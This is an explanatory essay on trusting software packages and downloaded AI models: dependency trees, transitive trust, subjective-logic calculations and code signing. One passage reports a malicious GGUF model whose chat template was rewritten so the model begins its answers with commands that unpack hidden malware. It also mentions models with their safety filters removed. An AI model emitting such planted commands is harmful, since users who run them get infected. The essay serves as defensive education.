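# Choosing whom to trust for software and AI models that cannot be checked

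## Whom do you trust when you install software or a model?

People who install a program or download an AI model to run on a laptop usually cannot check what it will do, so they rely on whoever published it. The publisher in turn relied on other people for components, tools and a place to offer the download, and the user has never heard of most of them. *Software Supply Chain Smells* (Schmid, Gaspar and colleagues, 2026) defines the software supply chain as the libraries, tools and infrastructure used to develop, build and publish a piece of software. Under this definition, an application's supply chain also includes the supply chains of everything it depends on. A *supply-chain attack* uses this chain to reach victims through software or models they obtained from a source they trusted.

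Programmers write *source code*, text that anyone who knows the programming language can read. For many languages, a tool called a compiler translates it into a *compiled program*, the machine instructions that the computer runs and that very few people can read. A *package* is a bundle of code that other programs can build on. Programmers fetch packages by name from a *registry*, a public download service such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. An *extension* is a small program that runs inside a bigger one, such as a web browser. An AI model consists mostly of *weights*, the learned numbers (often billions of them) that determine what a neural network does. Here, an *artifact* is any of these files once a user installs or loads it, and its *source* is the person, project, company or platform it came from.

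A *hash* is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. If two people get the same hash, they almost certainly have identical files, but they can't tell from the hash whether the files are any good.

### A package with 800 dependencies

Suppose a developer installs a JavaScript package with 800 transitive dependencies. A *dependency* is software that another piece of software needs, and a *transitive dependency* is a dependency of a dependency, at any depth. When the developer types the package's name, a tool called a package manager finds and downloads the packages it needs, then the packages those need, and so on until nothing is missing. The developer's machine now has more than 800 packages, only one of which the developer chose.

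Eight hundred is a lot. Arafat (2025), in *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?*, took 50 popular projects from each of ten registries and found an average of 74.9 transitive dependencies in Maven (the main registry for Java), 52.8 in npm and only 6.1 in PyPI. But the growth is steep even in ordinary cases. In Arafat's example of a typical Java project, the author asks for eight packages and gets 127, and a single one of the eight, a starter kit for web applications, brings in 47 others. (Published averages vary a good deal with the method. *PyPitfall* (2025) gives 129.6 for PyPI, but that figure counts a package again each time it reappears in the tree, which probably explains much of the gap.)

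Schmid and colleagues cite an older estimate that installing an average npm package means trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers, the people who look after a package and can publish new versions. At that ratio, 800 packages would have about 400 maintainers, or somewhat fewer if some of them look after dozens of packages each.

The list of 800 still leaves out the software used to make the packages. Each maintainer bundled or compiled the code with some tool, tested it with others, and published it, often through an automated script on somebody else's server. Those tools never reach the user's machine, so no scan of that machine will find them. In 2025 an attacker altered reviewdog/actions-setup, a small script that projects run on GitHub, a site where programmers keep and publish source code. *Supply chain attacks are exploiting our assumptions*, by the security firm Trail of Bits,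 describes how the attack probably spread. A script called eslint-changed-files relied on the altered one, the popular changed-files relied on eslint-changed-files, and thousands of projects ran changed-files, though few of their users can have known that any of the three scripts existed.

Attackers targeted the publishing step again in November 2026, abusing the automated release workflows that turn the Ethersphere project's code into downloads. They sent out versions of its bee-js library and Swarm Desktop program that stole the keys to users' cryptocurrency wallets, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Compromise Ethersphere's bee-js and Swarm Desktop to Deliver Wallet-Stealing Malware* (2026).

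### A community fine-tune

The chain of trust behind a community-made AI model is shorter. Suppose a user wants a chatbot that runs on a laptop and picks a *fine-tune*, an existing model that somebody has trained further, perhaps to write better fiction.

When you install a model, you first trust the laboratory that trained the base model and released its weights. The laboratory may well have kept the training data private. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, found that models with openly available training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025 on Hugging Face, the main *model hub* (a public service for downloading weights). Because laboratories can release weights without the data, people in the field distinguish open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, from open-source models, whose makers also describe the training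 data in detail.

The next party to trust is the fine-tuner, who may be a company or one person using a pseudonym. On Hugging Face, users with no affiliation accounted for 39% of downloads in 2025, slightly more than companies did. The hub lets publishers name the base model they started from, but *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) points out that this field is optional and that no mechanism exists to verify it. Knowing the base model matters because its weaknesses carry over to fine-tunes. Prompts that attackers have tuned against a base model work better on its fine-tunes than prompts tuned against an unrelated model.

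The fine-tune is probably still too big for the laptop, so somebody compresses it. The usual method is quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, often four instead of sixteen, and loses some accuracy. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, observe that someone other than the model's provider usually does the compression, so even when a laboratory signs its weights, the signature covers a file the user never runs. They examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of compressed models, from 61 publishers, and found that none recorded everything an outsider would need to repeat the compression and compare the results. They still managed to do this for several files after working out the missing settings, so the problem is mostly poor record-keeping and could improve. Longpre and colleagues found that three groups that repackage other people's models accounted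 for over 22% of recent downloads.

The model hub stores and serves the compressed file, and a program such as llama.cpp or LM Studio opens it on the laptop and runs the model. That program is ordinary software with its own authors and build tools, so it has the same problems as the JavaScript package. A model file can also do the kind of damage that ordinary software can. *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026) reported a flaw that let malicious models run an attacker's code.

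### Why the user cannot check

Publishers often release commercial software as a compiled program without its source code, so a specialist who wants to know what it does has to work backwards from the machine instructions. Open-source packages can have the same problem when their registry page has no working link to the source code, which Schmid and colleagues count as a warning sign. Such a link is useful even to people who never read the code. Developers became suspicious of ctx, a Python package, because a new release had appeared while the linked source code had not changed in years. An attacker had taken the package over. But even the source code may not reveal tampering. In 1984, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described how a doctored compiler could plant a hidden entrance in a program whose source code was clean.

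The source code of the 800 packages is mostly public, but there is too much of it to review. A reviewer who spent one hour on each package would need twenty working weeks, and by then many of the packages would have new versions. Trail of Bits' engineers call it impractical to audit every line of code one depends on. Schmid and colleagues write that in practice developers give updates "blind approvals".

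Anyone can print out the numbers in a model's weights, but reading them does not reveal how the model will behave, or whether a particular phrase will make it behave differently. Some other parts of a model file are easier to interpret. GGUF, a common format for compressed models, includes a *chat template*, a small program that arranges the conversation into the exact text the model receives. Software can inspect the template for tampering without running the model. This is worth doing, but it does not check the weights.

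A customer with enough bargaining power can demand to see withheld source code, and more reviewers with better tools can check more of the code that is public. Neither helps much with model weights. A user who loads a model through ordinary software may have to trust withheld code, unreviewed public code and weights all at once.

### How a source fails

Some sources are malicious from the start. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) described eight packages that attackers had put on npm since August 2023. The clearest case among models is in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026). In November 2026, Düzgün scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total.

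KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) records that one of the five was named Huihui-Qwen3.5-9B-abliterated-GGUF and came from an account called Mir2k. The name appears to show the model's origins. Qwen3.5-9B is a base model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Huihui looks like the name of whoever modified it. "Abliterated" means that someone has removed the model's safety filters. Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026) reports that the hub had more than 6,500 models with that or a similar label in July. The name would therefore not have stood out.

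Mir2k had attached a Windows remote-control program to the end of the file, past the point where loaders stop reading, so it had no effect on the model. Then, on 26 November, Mir2k rewrote the chat template so that the model would begin its answers with a line of commands. If a user copied and ran that line, it would unpack the hidden program. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but KIberblick found a copy of one of the other malicious files on Ollama, another download service, and recognised it by its hash without downloading the model.

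An honest source can become unsafe if somebody breaks into it. Muncaster (2026) reported in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* that a self-spreading program had got into more than 400 legitimate packages. The day before, Underhill (2026) had traced malware in hundreds of packages to one compromised GitHub account in *GitHub Account Breach Fuels Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack*, and this may well be the same outbreak under another name. Such break-ins reach far more people than fake packages do. *Compromised npm packages account for most exposure in study* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a study by the data company Databricks of roughly 5,400 malicious npm packages from the eleven months to October 2026. Hijacked legitimate packages made up 7% of the total but over 99% of the recorded download exposure.

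Sources can also change hands after users have come to trust them. The maintainer of event-stream, a JavaScript package, passed the project to a newcomer, who added a malicious dependency. An attacker took over ctx without its maintainer's consent by getting hold of the expired domain behind the maintainer's email address. At XZ Utils, a compression tool for Linux, a contributor did more than two years of legitimate work, gained a maintainer's powers and then planted a backdoor, which came to light in March 2024. Most changes of ownership are not malicious. Nvidia, the chipmaker, agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), promised that the hub would stay open to models from every builder, but the hub's 18 million users formed their opinion of it under different owners.

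Some sources are merely careless. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) deals with compressed models in public registries that do not work, even though no one attacked them. Carelessness can also let an attacker in. Codecov, a maker of testing tools, left a key in a public file. In January 2021 attackers found it, altered one of the company's scripts, and collected customers' passwords and keys for months.

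A long clean record is decent evidence that a publisher means well and takes care, although the XZ contributor showed that a patient attacker can build such a record. It is weaker evidence that the publisher won't be broken into, because intruders look for packages that many people already trust. It is hardly any evidence of how the package's next owner will behave.

### Large platform or small publisher

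Users often seem to be choosing between a large platform that vets what it offers, such as an app store, and a small individual source, such as a developer's own page. The platform has staff and automated scanners, and can withdraw a bad file. It is also a more valuable target for attackers (Stokel-Walker notes that AI agents hacked Hugging Face itself earlier in 2026). The individual may be someone whose work the user has followed for years, and may also be a tired volunteer whose account is protected by a single password.

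Most small publishers reach their users through a large platform, so a person who gets a compressed fine-tune "from Hugging Face" has chosen both a platform and an unaffiliated stranger who publishes on it. Mir2k was on Hugging Face. The fake rustdecimal package of 2022, whose name lacked only the underscore in the popular rust_decimal, was on crates.io, the official registry for the Rust language. How much the platform's name should count depends on how it screens files before publishing them, which varies widely. PyPI and npm removed thousands of malicious packages in 2024 alone, according to Trail of Bits, and all of them had first been available for download.

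## If I trust a source, must I trust everyone it trusts?

A developer who trusts a package's maintainer usually hasn't judged the people whose code the maintainer chose to include. Trusting those people because the maintainer trusts them is called *transitive trust*. Computer scientists disagree about whether Alice trusts Carol whenever Alice trusts Bob and Bob trusts Carol, partly because they mean different things by "trust".

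### The case that trust does not pass along

Christianson and Harbison (1997), in *Why isn't trust transitive?*, argued that nobody has to accept the common assumption that if Alice trusts Bob, she automatically trusts everyone he trusts. Under that assumption, Bob can add people to the list of those Alice trusts without asking her, and perhaps without her ever finding out. Some people thought they had proved that trust works this way, but Christianson and Harbison argued that the supposed proofs rest on implausible logical assumptions.

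Christianson (2013) developed the argument in *Living in an Impossible World*, where trusting Bob means acting as if he will respect one's interests while knowing that he might not. Alice may feel safe in a room with a psychopath who is shackled to the wall, but she isn't trusting him, because he can't do anything to her. People need trust where they lack certainty, and trusting exposes them to risk, so a well-designed system should require its users to trust as little as possible. Much of the work on online reputation instead treats trust as a good thing and looks for ways to spread it.

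Suppose Alice trusts Bob, and Bob trusts Rob. Alice believes Rob is a thief, but Bob hasn't looked into it. If trust passes along automatically, Alice ends up trusting Rob too. Bob may also not disclose whom he trusts, for commercial reasons or just for privacy, and then Alice can't work out her own risks.

Christianson's main example concerns public keys. A public key is a published number that lets anyone check that a message came from the holder of the matching secret key. A *certificate authority* is an organisation that vouches for whose key it is. In the example, authority A sits above authorities B and C. Edwina, a client of B, wants the key of George, a client of C. Neither B nor A knows George's key, so Edwina has to trust B, B has to trust A, and A has to trust C. A client of C may also want the key of a client of B, which requires trust in the opposite direction. As a result, all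 the authorities have to trust one another, and every client has to trust all of them. Christianson calls this arrangement "hopelessly risky". Edwina chose only B, but a careless authority she has never heard of could give her a false key for George.

Christianson also tries to prove that trust is transitive, in order to see where the proof fails. In this proof, Alice trusts Bob about a claim if she would believe it on hearing that Bob had made it. Suppose Carol tells Alice something. Alice knows that Bob trusts Carol, so she reasons that Bob would believe it if he knew Carol had said it. She thinks Bob is competent, so she should believe whatever he would believe, which means she should believe Carol. The flaw is that the argument never uses Bob's honesty, so it would work just as well if Bob were a liar.

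The counterexample is a little contrived, but it works. Carol keeps the spare key to Bob's online account. She faces a permanent shutdown while Bob is offline, and must either publish the key so that Bob can still get in, or destroy it so that nobody else can. Bob would want it destroyed, but Alice doesn't know that. Carol gives Alice a string of characters and asks her to pass it on to Bob as his key. Bob will understand that Carol has destroyed the real key. Alice now falsely believes that the string is Bob's key, yet Carol did what Bob wanted and Bob never told Alice anything. Alice wrongly assumed that Carol's words meant the same to Bob as they did to her.

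### Relying on people without trusting them

Reliance, unlike trust, passes along a chain. In Christianson's example, Alice relies on Bob to issue a security certificate for her software, and Bob relies on Carol to run the tests, so Alice relies on Carol whether she knows it or not. (The philosophical essay *Normative trust as an equivalence relation* also treats reliance as transitive.) But the tests are public, so if Alice has the skill to repeat them, she can find out whether Bob did his job and needn't trust anyone.

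Christianson also distinguishes trusting people from believing they are trustworthy. Alice may believe Bob is trustworthy but never have a reason to depend on him. She may also depend on him despite doubting him, because she has no alternative or because an insurer will cover the loss.

The developer with 800 transitive dependencies relies on all of them. Code in a package usually runs with the same permissions as the program that loads it, so even a maintainer five levels down whom the developer distrusts can often reach the same files as the maintainer the developer picked. Christianson mentions a similar definition of trust from the security engineer Ross Anderson, in which Alice trusts Bob if Bob can violate her security policy, meaning her rules about what must never happen. By Anderson's definition, the developer trusts about 400 maintainers.

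Trust, in the sense of belief, does not have to pass from one source to the next, because choosing a package gives you no reason to think well of everyone behind its dependencies. But withholding that trust protects you very little, since you can distrust whoever wrote a dependency and still be running their code.

The argument does support cutting the chain of trust deliberately, which Christianson calls trust confinement. A user can check a component, or arrange not to need it. According to *transitive trust* (2026), an essay on how package maintainers depend on one another, large companies do a version of this by copying outside code into their own systems and rebuilding it there. Even these companies use compilers and hardware made by others, so at some point they trust things they haven't checked. Most developers stop checking much earlier. They can run a tool such as npm audit, which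 reports known flaws in the packages they have installed, but the registry doesn't show how much a release's maintainer checks. They also rely on code that nobody has written yet, since one update command can replace versions throughout the dependency tree in seconds.

### When a recommendation carries trust

The computer scientists Audun Jøsang and Simon Pope held that trust can reasonably pass along a chain of recommendations if the chain meets some conditions. Jøsang (2007), in *Trust and Reputation Systems*, explains this with a search for a car mechanic. Alice asks Bob, who doesn't know a mechanic but knows Claire, and Claire recommends Eric. If the chain meets the conditions, Alice can reasonably come to trust Eric.

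Every link except the last must be *referral trust*, which is trust in someone's recommendations. The last link, from Claire to Eric, must be *functional trust*, which is trust that Eric will do the job well and honestly. All the links must also share a scope, in this case car repair. Suppose Alice trusts Bob only as a babysitter, and Bob trusts Eric as a mechanic. That gives Alice no reason to trust Eric with her child or her car. The last link may have a narrower scope than the others. For example, a good judge of mechanics can recommend one just for changing wheels.

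Jøsang also assumes that Bob tells Alice whom he trusts. This answers much of Christianson and Harbison's objection, because Bob can no longer add Rob to Alice's list without telling her. The two sides are closer than they seem, because Jøsang uses the chain to estimate how reliable Eric is, and Christianson would call the result a belief in trustworthiness. Jøsang, too, separates that estimate from the decision to depend on someone. For example, a person might refuse to climb down a worn rope in a fire drill but use it in a real fire, even though their opinion of the rope hasn't changed.

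The conditions are not quite enough. Christianson gives his own garage example, in which Bob honestly recommends Carol, who has always serviced his car well. Alice gets worse service, because Carol fancies Bob and had been making a special effort for him. The referral was sincere, the scope was right and Bob's trust in Carol was justified, but he couldn't know that Carol treats other customers differently. A malicious package can mislead the maintainer who tests it in the same way, by running harmlessly on the maintainer's computer and doing its damage somewhere else.

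Ordinary dependencies often don't meet the conditions. A developer who installs a package for formatting dates trusts its maintainer to format dates, and may never have considered whether that maintainer is a good judge of other people's security. The maintainer may have picked a dependency because it handles time zones well. The developer has functional trust in the maintainer but not the referral trust the conditions require, and nobody in the chain has recommended anything as safe. *Transitive trust* attributes the success of packages with 800 dependencies to each maintainer choosing reasonably well. The system has held up better than one might expect, but maintainers' past behavior doesn't give the developer a recommendation to weigh.

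A company's security team that publishes a list of packages it has reviewed comes much closer to what Jøsang and Pope had in mind, because the team is recommending packages on purpose and for the right reason. Albrecht and Reitmann (2026), in *DCI*, adopt Jøsang and Pope's conditions for software in arguing for a tool that scores dependencies.

For everyone in a group to trust everyone else, the group seems to need to be small. *The Topology of Communities of Trust* puts the typical size of the few communities that come near this ideal at between three and fifteen members. One large software package can have many times that number of maintainers behind it.

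### Putting numbers on a chain

Jøsang's *subjective logic* is a method for calculating with trust that keeps uncertainty separate from distrust. An opinion of a statement, such as "Eric is reliable", has three parts that add up to 1: belief (b), disbelief (d) and uncertainty (u). Someone who has never heard of Eric has an opinion of (0, 0, 1), while someone who has seen him succeed and fail equally often, many times over, has an opinion close to (0.5, 0.5, 0).

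The numbers come from experience. With p good experiences and n bad ones, Škorić, de Hoogh and Zannone (2014), in *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty*, give the standard conversion as

b = p / (p + n + 2)  
d = n / (p + n + 2)  
u = 2 / (p + n + 2)

An opinion of (0.9, 0, 0.1) therefore corresponds to 18 good experiences and no bad ones. The 2 determines how quickly confidence grows with experience. Škorić and colleagues show that any other positive number would satisfy the same basic requirements, so using 2 is partly a matter of choice.

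When Alice hears an opinion from Bob, she *discounts* it according to her opinion of Bob as a recommender. If her opinion of Bob is (b₁, d₁, u₁) and Bob's opinion of the package is (b₂, d₂, u₂), her own opinion of the package becomes

b = b₁ × b₂  
d = b₁ × d₂  
u = d₁ + u₁ + b₁ × u₂

Whether Alice distrusts Bob or knows nothing about him, his opinion of a package leaves her uncertain about it. Even if she is sure that Bob is a terrible judge, she doesn't conclude from his praise that the package must be bad. This rule is still in use, and *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026) gives it in the same form.

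Suppose Alice trusts Bob, Bob trusts Claire, and Claire trusts a package, each with an opinion of (0.9, 0, 0.1). After two links, belief is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and uncertainty is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. After the third, belief is 0.81 × 0.9 = 0.729 and uncertainty is 0.19 + 0.81 × 0.1 = 0.271. Disbelief stays at zero because nobody has had a bad experience. If we convert this result back into experience, Alice is about as confident as if she had used the package herself five times without trouble, although each opinion in the chain rests on 18 good experiences. With seven such links, belief would fall below one half.

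Subjective logic turns an opinion into a single probability by adding part of the uncertainty u to the belief b, using the formula b + a × u. Here a is the probability that the statement is true before anyone has any evidence. For the statement "this package is not malicious", a is 1 minus the *base rate*, the share of all packages from that kind of source that are malicious. If half of them are malicious, the chain gives a probability of 0.729 + 0.5 × 0.271, or about 86%, that the package is not malicious. If one in a thousand is malicious, the probability is 99.97%.

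When disbelief is zero, as here, the probability that the package is malicious is the uncertainty times the base rate. Three good recommendations in a row therefore cut Alice's risk to 27% of the base rate. If the base rate is one in a thousand, her risk is now about one in 3,700. The base rate itself has to come from measuring how often each kind of source turns out to be malicious.

Jøsang's 2016 version of the rule depends even more on prior assumptions. It replaces the belief at each referral link with the full probability, b + a × u, so an assumption about how many recommenders are reliable now enters at every step. *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026), a paper about AI systems that plan by imagining future events, restates this version. The table applies both rules to the three-link chain. For simplicity, it uses the same a for recommenders and packages, though in practice they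 would probably differ.

| Prior probability (a) at every link | Result, older rule | Result, 2016 rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 77.1% |
| 50% | 86.5% | 90.6% |
| 90% | 97.3% | 98.8% |
| 99.9% | 99.97% | 99.99% |

Changing the rule matters less here than changing the assumption about the population.

Škorić and colleagues' deeper complaint is that the older rule can discard almost all of a recommender's evidence. Suppose Alice has had 18 good experiences with Bob's recommendations, and Bob has had 1,000 good experiences with a package. After discounting, Bob's opinion is worth only about 17.6 good experiences to Alice, and it would be worth barely more if he had had a million. (The paper puts the limit at a quarter of Alice's own evidence about Bob, which looks like an algebra slip, but the complaint still holds.) They propose discounting the evidence itself, so that if Alice gives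 Bob's experience nine-tenths weight, his 1,000 good experiences count as 900.

A more basic worry is that all such formulas treat past behaviour as representative of future behaviour. Under subjective logic, the XZ Utils contributor's rating would have risen slightly with each honest contribution before the backdoor.

### Two recommendations or one?

Two people recommending the same package ought to be more convincing than one. Subjective logic combines independent opinions by adding up the experience behind them. Suppose another of Alice's friends, Dana, also recommends the package, and the chain through Dana is as strong as the one through Bob. Each chain counts as about 5.4 good experiences. Together they count as 10.8, and Alice's belief rises from 0.729 to 0.843.

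But if Bob and Dana both got their opinion from Claire, Alice has counted Claire's 18 experiences twice. She should first combine what Bob and Dana know about Claire's judgement, assuming each knows her independently, and then apply the result to Claire's opinion once, which gives a belief of 0.806. A second friend vouching for Claire raises Alice's belief, but by less than a second person trying the package would.

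The mistake gets worse with more friends. If ten of them repeated Claire's opinion and Alice added up their reports, her belief would reach 0.964. That is higher than Claire's own 0.9, even though Claire is the only one of them who has used the package.

Škorić and colleagues show that the same mistake can occur with only one adviser. Bob tests the medicinal qualities of chocolate on Monday and again on Tuesday, then tells Alice both results. She can discount the two results separately and then combine them, or combine them first and discount once. In their numerical example, the first method gives her an uncertainty of 0.345 and the second 0.449. She has the same information either way, but discounting separately uses her opinion of Bob twice and makes her too confident.

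The remedy in subjective logic is to arrange the calculation so that every link appears exactly once. Škorić and colleagues point out that some networks, including those that contain loops, can't be arranged like this, so the user has to discard some information. Their own rule, which discounts evidence, gives the same answer for the chocolate whichever way Alice does the calculation. But she can't learn from any rule that Dana was only repeating Claire, so somebody has to keep track of where each opinion came from.

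Jøsang therefore recommends that people base referrals only on first-hand experience. If Bob has only Claire's opinion to offer, he should pass it on unaltered instead of turning it into his own. Download counts do nearly the reverse. When a developer asks for one package and the package manager fetches 800, each of the 800 gains a download, though the developer has formed an opinion of at most one.

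Philosophers have studied the same problem with expert advice. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks when a second expert's agreement with the first gives a layperson more reason to believe the first. He uses the example of a guru whose slavish followers believe whatever the guru believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, but their agreement adds no evidence for someone who has already heard the guru.

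Goldman shows this with probabilities, and the argument also applies to software. If a reviewer recommends 90% of safe packages and 10% of unsafe ones, a recommendation is nine times as likely for a safe package as for an unsafe one, so it multiplies the odds of safety by nine. If Alice starts at even odds, one recommendation makes her 90% sure the package is safe. A second reviewer who is just as good and works independently multiplies the odds by nine again, to 81 to 1, or almost 99%. If the second reviewer only copies the first, the second recommendation is certain to follow the first whether or not the package is safe, so the odds don't change and Alice stays at 90%.

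If the second reviewer follows the first only 80% of the time, but is no more likely to do so when the package is safe than when it isn't, their agreement still adds no evidence. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". But the second reviewer can read everything the first wrote and still add evidence, provided they would have been more likely to object if the package had been unsafe.

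The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people may assume experts are independent until they have a reason to think otherwise. Goldman disagreed, because experts in one field often take their views from the same third expert. For software, Goldman's caution seems the better default. Two security scanners that use the same list of known flaws will usually agree, and both will miss anything that isn't on the list. An endorsement from one engineer who has read the code may be better evidence than many endorsements from people who haven't.

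### What 800 dependencies add up to

A chain of recommendations and a tree of dependencies fail in different ways. If Bob turns out to be a useless judge, Alice knows no more about Eric than she did before, but a malicious dependency can do damage itself, and its depth in the tree makes little difference. The risk from dependencies therefore depends mostly on how many there are, while the reliability of a single recommendation depends on the length of the chain.

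Suppose each dependency has the same probability q of compromise within a year, and that the compromises are independent of one another. The chance that all n dependencies get through the year is (1 − q) multiplied by itself n times, so the chance that at least one does not is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a program has 800 dependencies and each has a 0.01% chance of being compromised in a given year, the chance that at least one is compromised that year is about 7.7%. If each has a 0.1% chance, the total is about 55%. These rates are illustrative, not measured. To keep the total at 1%, each dependency would need a yearly risk of about one in 80,000, which would be hard for volunteers to achieve.

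Smaller dependency trees carry much less risk. Arafat found an average of 52.8 transitive dependencies in npm and 6.1 in PyPI. At a yearly risk of 0.1% per dependency, the total is about 5% a year for the npm average and about 0.6% for the PyPI average. The calculation overstates the danger to any one user, who is harmed only if they install the bad version before somebody withdraws it and the malicious code then runs on their machine.

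The independence assumption is clearly false, since many packages share maintainers. Suppose 400 people maintain the 800 packages, two each, and an attacker who takes over an account gets both of its packages. If each account has a 0.1% chance of being taken over in a year, the chance of at least one compromise that year falls from 55% to 33%. But each compromise now affects two packages, so the expected number of compromised packages is still 0.8 a year.

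The 33% figure is also correct only if an account with two packages is no more likely to be attacked than an account with one. That is doubtful, because attackers prefer accounts that give them access to more users. If the risk per account doubled to 0.2%, the total risk would be back at 55%, and each successful attack would compromise two packages.

Packages can also share the systems that publish them. The blogger Voss describes an attack in 2026 that stole credentials from the memory of automated build systems and used them to publish malicious versions of 172 packages on npm and PyPI. The attack came in two waves, on 29 April and 11 May, whereas independent failures would have been scattered across the year.

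If each of the 800 packages has a 0.1% chance of being compromised in a year, the chance that at least one is compromised ranges from 0.1%, if they all fail together, to 80%, if no two ever fail in the same year. The true figure depends on who shares accounts and tools with whom, which a count of packages does not show. A developer who wants a smaller risk should therefore look at maintainers as well as packages. Dropping a maintainer's only package removes that person's account from the tree, but if the maintainer has ten packages there, the account can do just as much harm after one is dropped.

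## What does a digital signature prove about software?

Trusting a maintainer doesn't help a developer if the downloaded file came from somebody else. Publishers address this by *code signing*, or attaching a digital signature to a program so that anyone can check who released it and whether it has changed since. Windows checks for a signature when a user installs a program, and warns the user if the signature is missing or invalid.

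### How signing works

The publisher makes a public key and a matching secret key, called the *private key*. To sign a program, the publisher calculates the file's hash and combines it with the private key to produce the signature, then ships the signature with the program. The user's computer hashes the file it received and uses the public key to check whether the signature fits that hash.

Small numbers are enough to show how this works in RSA, a common signing method. Suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the file's hash is 5. The publisher raises the hash to the power of the private key, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder:

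5⁷ = 78,125 = 2,367 × 33 + 14

The signature is 14. The user raises it to the power of 3, divides by 33 and again keeps the remainder:

14³ = 2,744 = 83 × 33 + 5

The result matches the hash, so the signature is valid. If someone had altered the file and its hash had become 6, the check would still give 5, and the mismatch would reveal the change. With numbers this small, anyone can work out the private key by factoring 33 into 3 × 11. Real RSA keys use numbers with more than 600 digits, and no publicly known method can factor those in a reasonable time on existing computers.

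A certificate authority checks the publisher's identity and then issues a *certificate*, a signed file that links the publisher's name to its public key. The operating system comes with a list of authorities that its maker accepts, so the computer can check the authority's signature on the certificate and then the publisher's signature on the program.

Certificates expire, but people keep using old programs. A separate service can therefore record when the publisher signed, so that the signature stays valid after the certificate expires, as Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*. If it turns out that a certificate was used to sign malware, the authority can *revoke* it, which means publishing a notice that computers should stop accepting it. The authority has to choose the date from which the revocation applies,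 and signatures timestamped before that date remain valid.

A valid signature shows that someone who held the private key signed this exact file, and that the file hasn't changed since. If the user trusts the authority that issued the certificate, the signature also shows that the authority was satisfied about the publisher's name. It doesn't show that the file is harmless. In Jøsang's terms, the authority has given no referral, because it vouched only for the publisher's name. Nor does the signature show that the publisher meant to release the file, since someone may have stolen the key, or the publisher may have signed without knowing what was inside.

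The second of these happened at SolarWinds, an American company whose Orion program monitors the networks of large organisations. In 2020 intruders, whom the US government later linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service, inserted a backdoor into Orion while SolarWinds was building it. SolarWinds then signed the update and sent it out as usual, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. The signature was valid because the intruders had made their change before SolarWinds signed the file, and nobody altered it afterwards.

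### How attackers get valid signatures

Zhao and colleagues collected 3.2 million malicious Windows files that had some kind of signature. About 1.33 million were malware in the strict sense, such as ransomware, and the rest were unwanted programs such as adware. Most of the malware, 1,092,762 files, had a signature that was malformed or didn't match the file. Attackers often copy a signature from another program, and Windows normally detects this.

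But 228,206 of the malware files had been signed with certificates from recognised authorities, and 91,346 files, about 7% of all the malware in the collection, still passed Windows' own checking tool. Checking signatures is therefore useful against careless attackers. The study doesn't show how likely a validly signed program is to be malicious, because the researchers started from files they already knew were bad.

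Attackers get certificates by stealing a company's private key, by impersonating a real company, or by making one up. The study could determine the method for only 536 of the 11,797 certificates that had signed malware. Owners kept using more than three quarters of the stolen certificates to sign legitimate software, so they had probably not noticed the theft. Some attackers repeatedly apply for certificates under slightly different names, such as "Apple" with a capital I in place of the l. MITRE's *Subvert Trust Controls*, a catalogue of attackers' methods, lists several groups that have used valid certificates, stolen or otherwise.

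Authorities had revoked only 17.6% of the 11,797 certificates. An earlier study had found 24%, though from a sample of just 111. One certificate from 2013 had signed 2,089 malware files and was still unrevoked. Revoking a stolen certificate can disable its owner's genuine programs, which may be one reason authorities hesitate.

Issuing certificates that expire quickly makes a stolen key useless sooner, but it doesn't stop an applicant who lies about their identity. Microsoft's *Exposing Fox Tempest* (2026) describes a criminal service that signed other people's malware with genuine Microsoft certificates, each valid for only 72 hours. The operators very likely passed the identity checks with stolen American and Canadian identities. One customer used the service to sign a fake Microsoft Teams installer, then bought advertisements that led people to it. Microsoft has revoked more than a thousand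 of the service's certificates.

Zhao and colleagues, whose data end in 2024, found unusually little abuse of Microsoft's certificates and suggested that the company might be very good at preventing it. Fox Tempest, which sold signatures to criminals, opened in May 2025. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (2026), customers paid thousands of dollars for signatures, and the operators tried to move to another signing service after Microsoft acted against them. Those prices suggest that a valid signature still gets malware past many defences, and that signatures are hard enough to obtain that criminals would rather pay someone else to get them.

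### Signing without a stored key

Open-source maintainers also have to look after their private keys for years. Sigstore, a free signing service released in 2021, removes that burden. The developer logs in with an existing account, such as one at Google or GitHub, and Sigstore issues a certificate, valid for a few minutes, that ties this identity to a new key. The developer signs the file and throws the key away, and Sigstore records the signature in a public log. Users check the log instead of keeping a list of trusted keys. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) reports 46 million signatures in the service's first 13 months.

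Because the log is public, developers can search it for signatures they never made. However, *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that the log records who signed a file but not which registry supplied it to the user.

Registries have applied the same idea to publishing. A maintainer traditionally uploads a new version with a password or a *token*, a long secret string that works like one, and anyone who steals it can upload too. Under *trusted publishing*, the maintainer tells the registry which automated build may publish the package. The build service then proves its identity with a short-lived credential, so there is no stored password to steal. PyPI introduced this in 2023, and EuroPython's *Should you trust Trusted Publishing?* (2026) notes that npm, crates.io and RubyGems (the Ruby registry) have followed.

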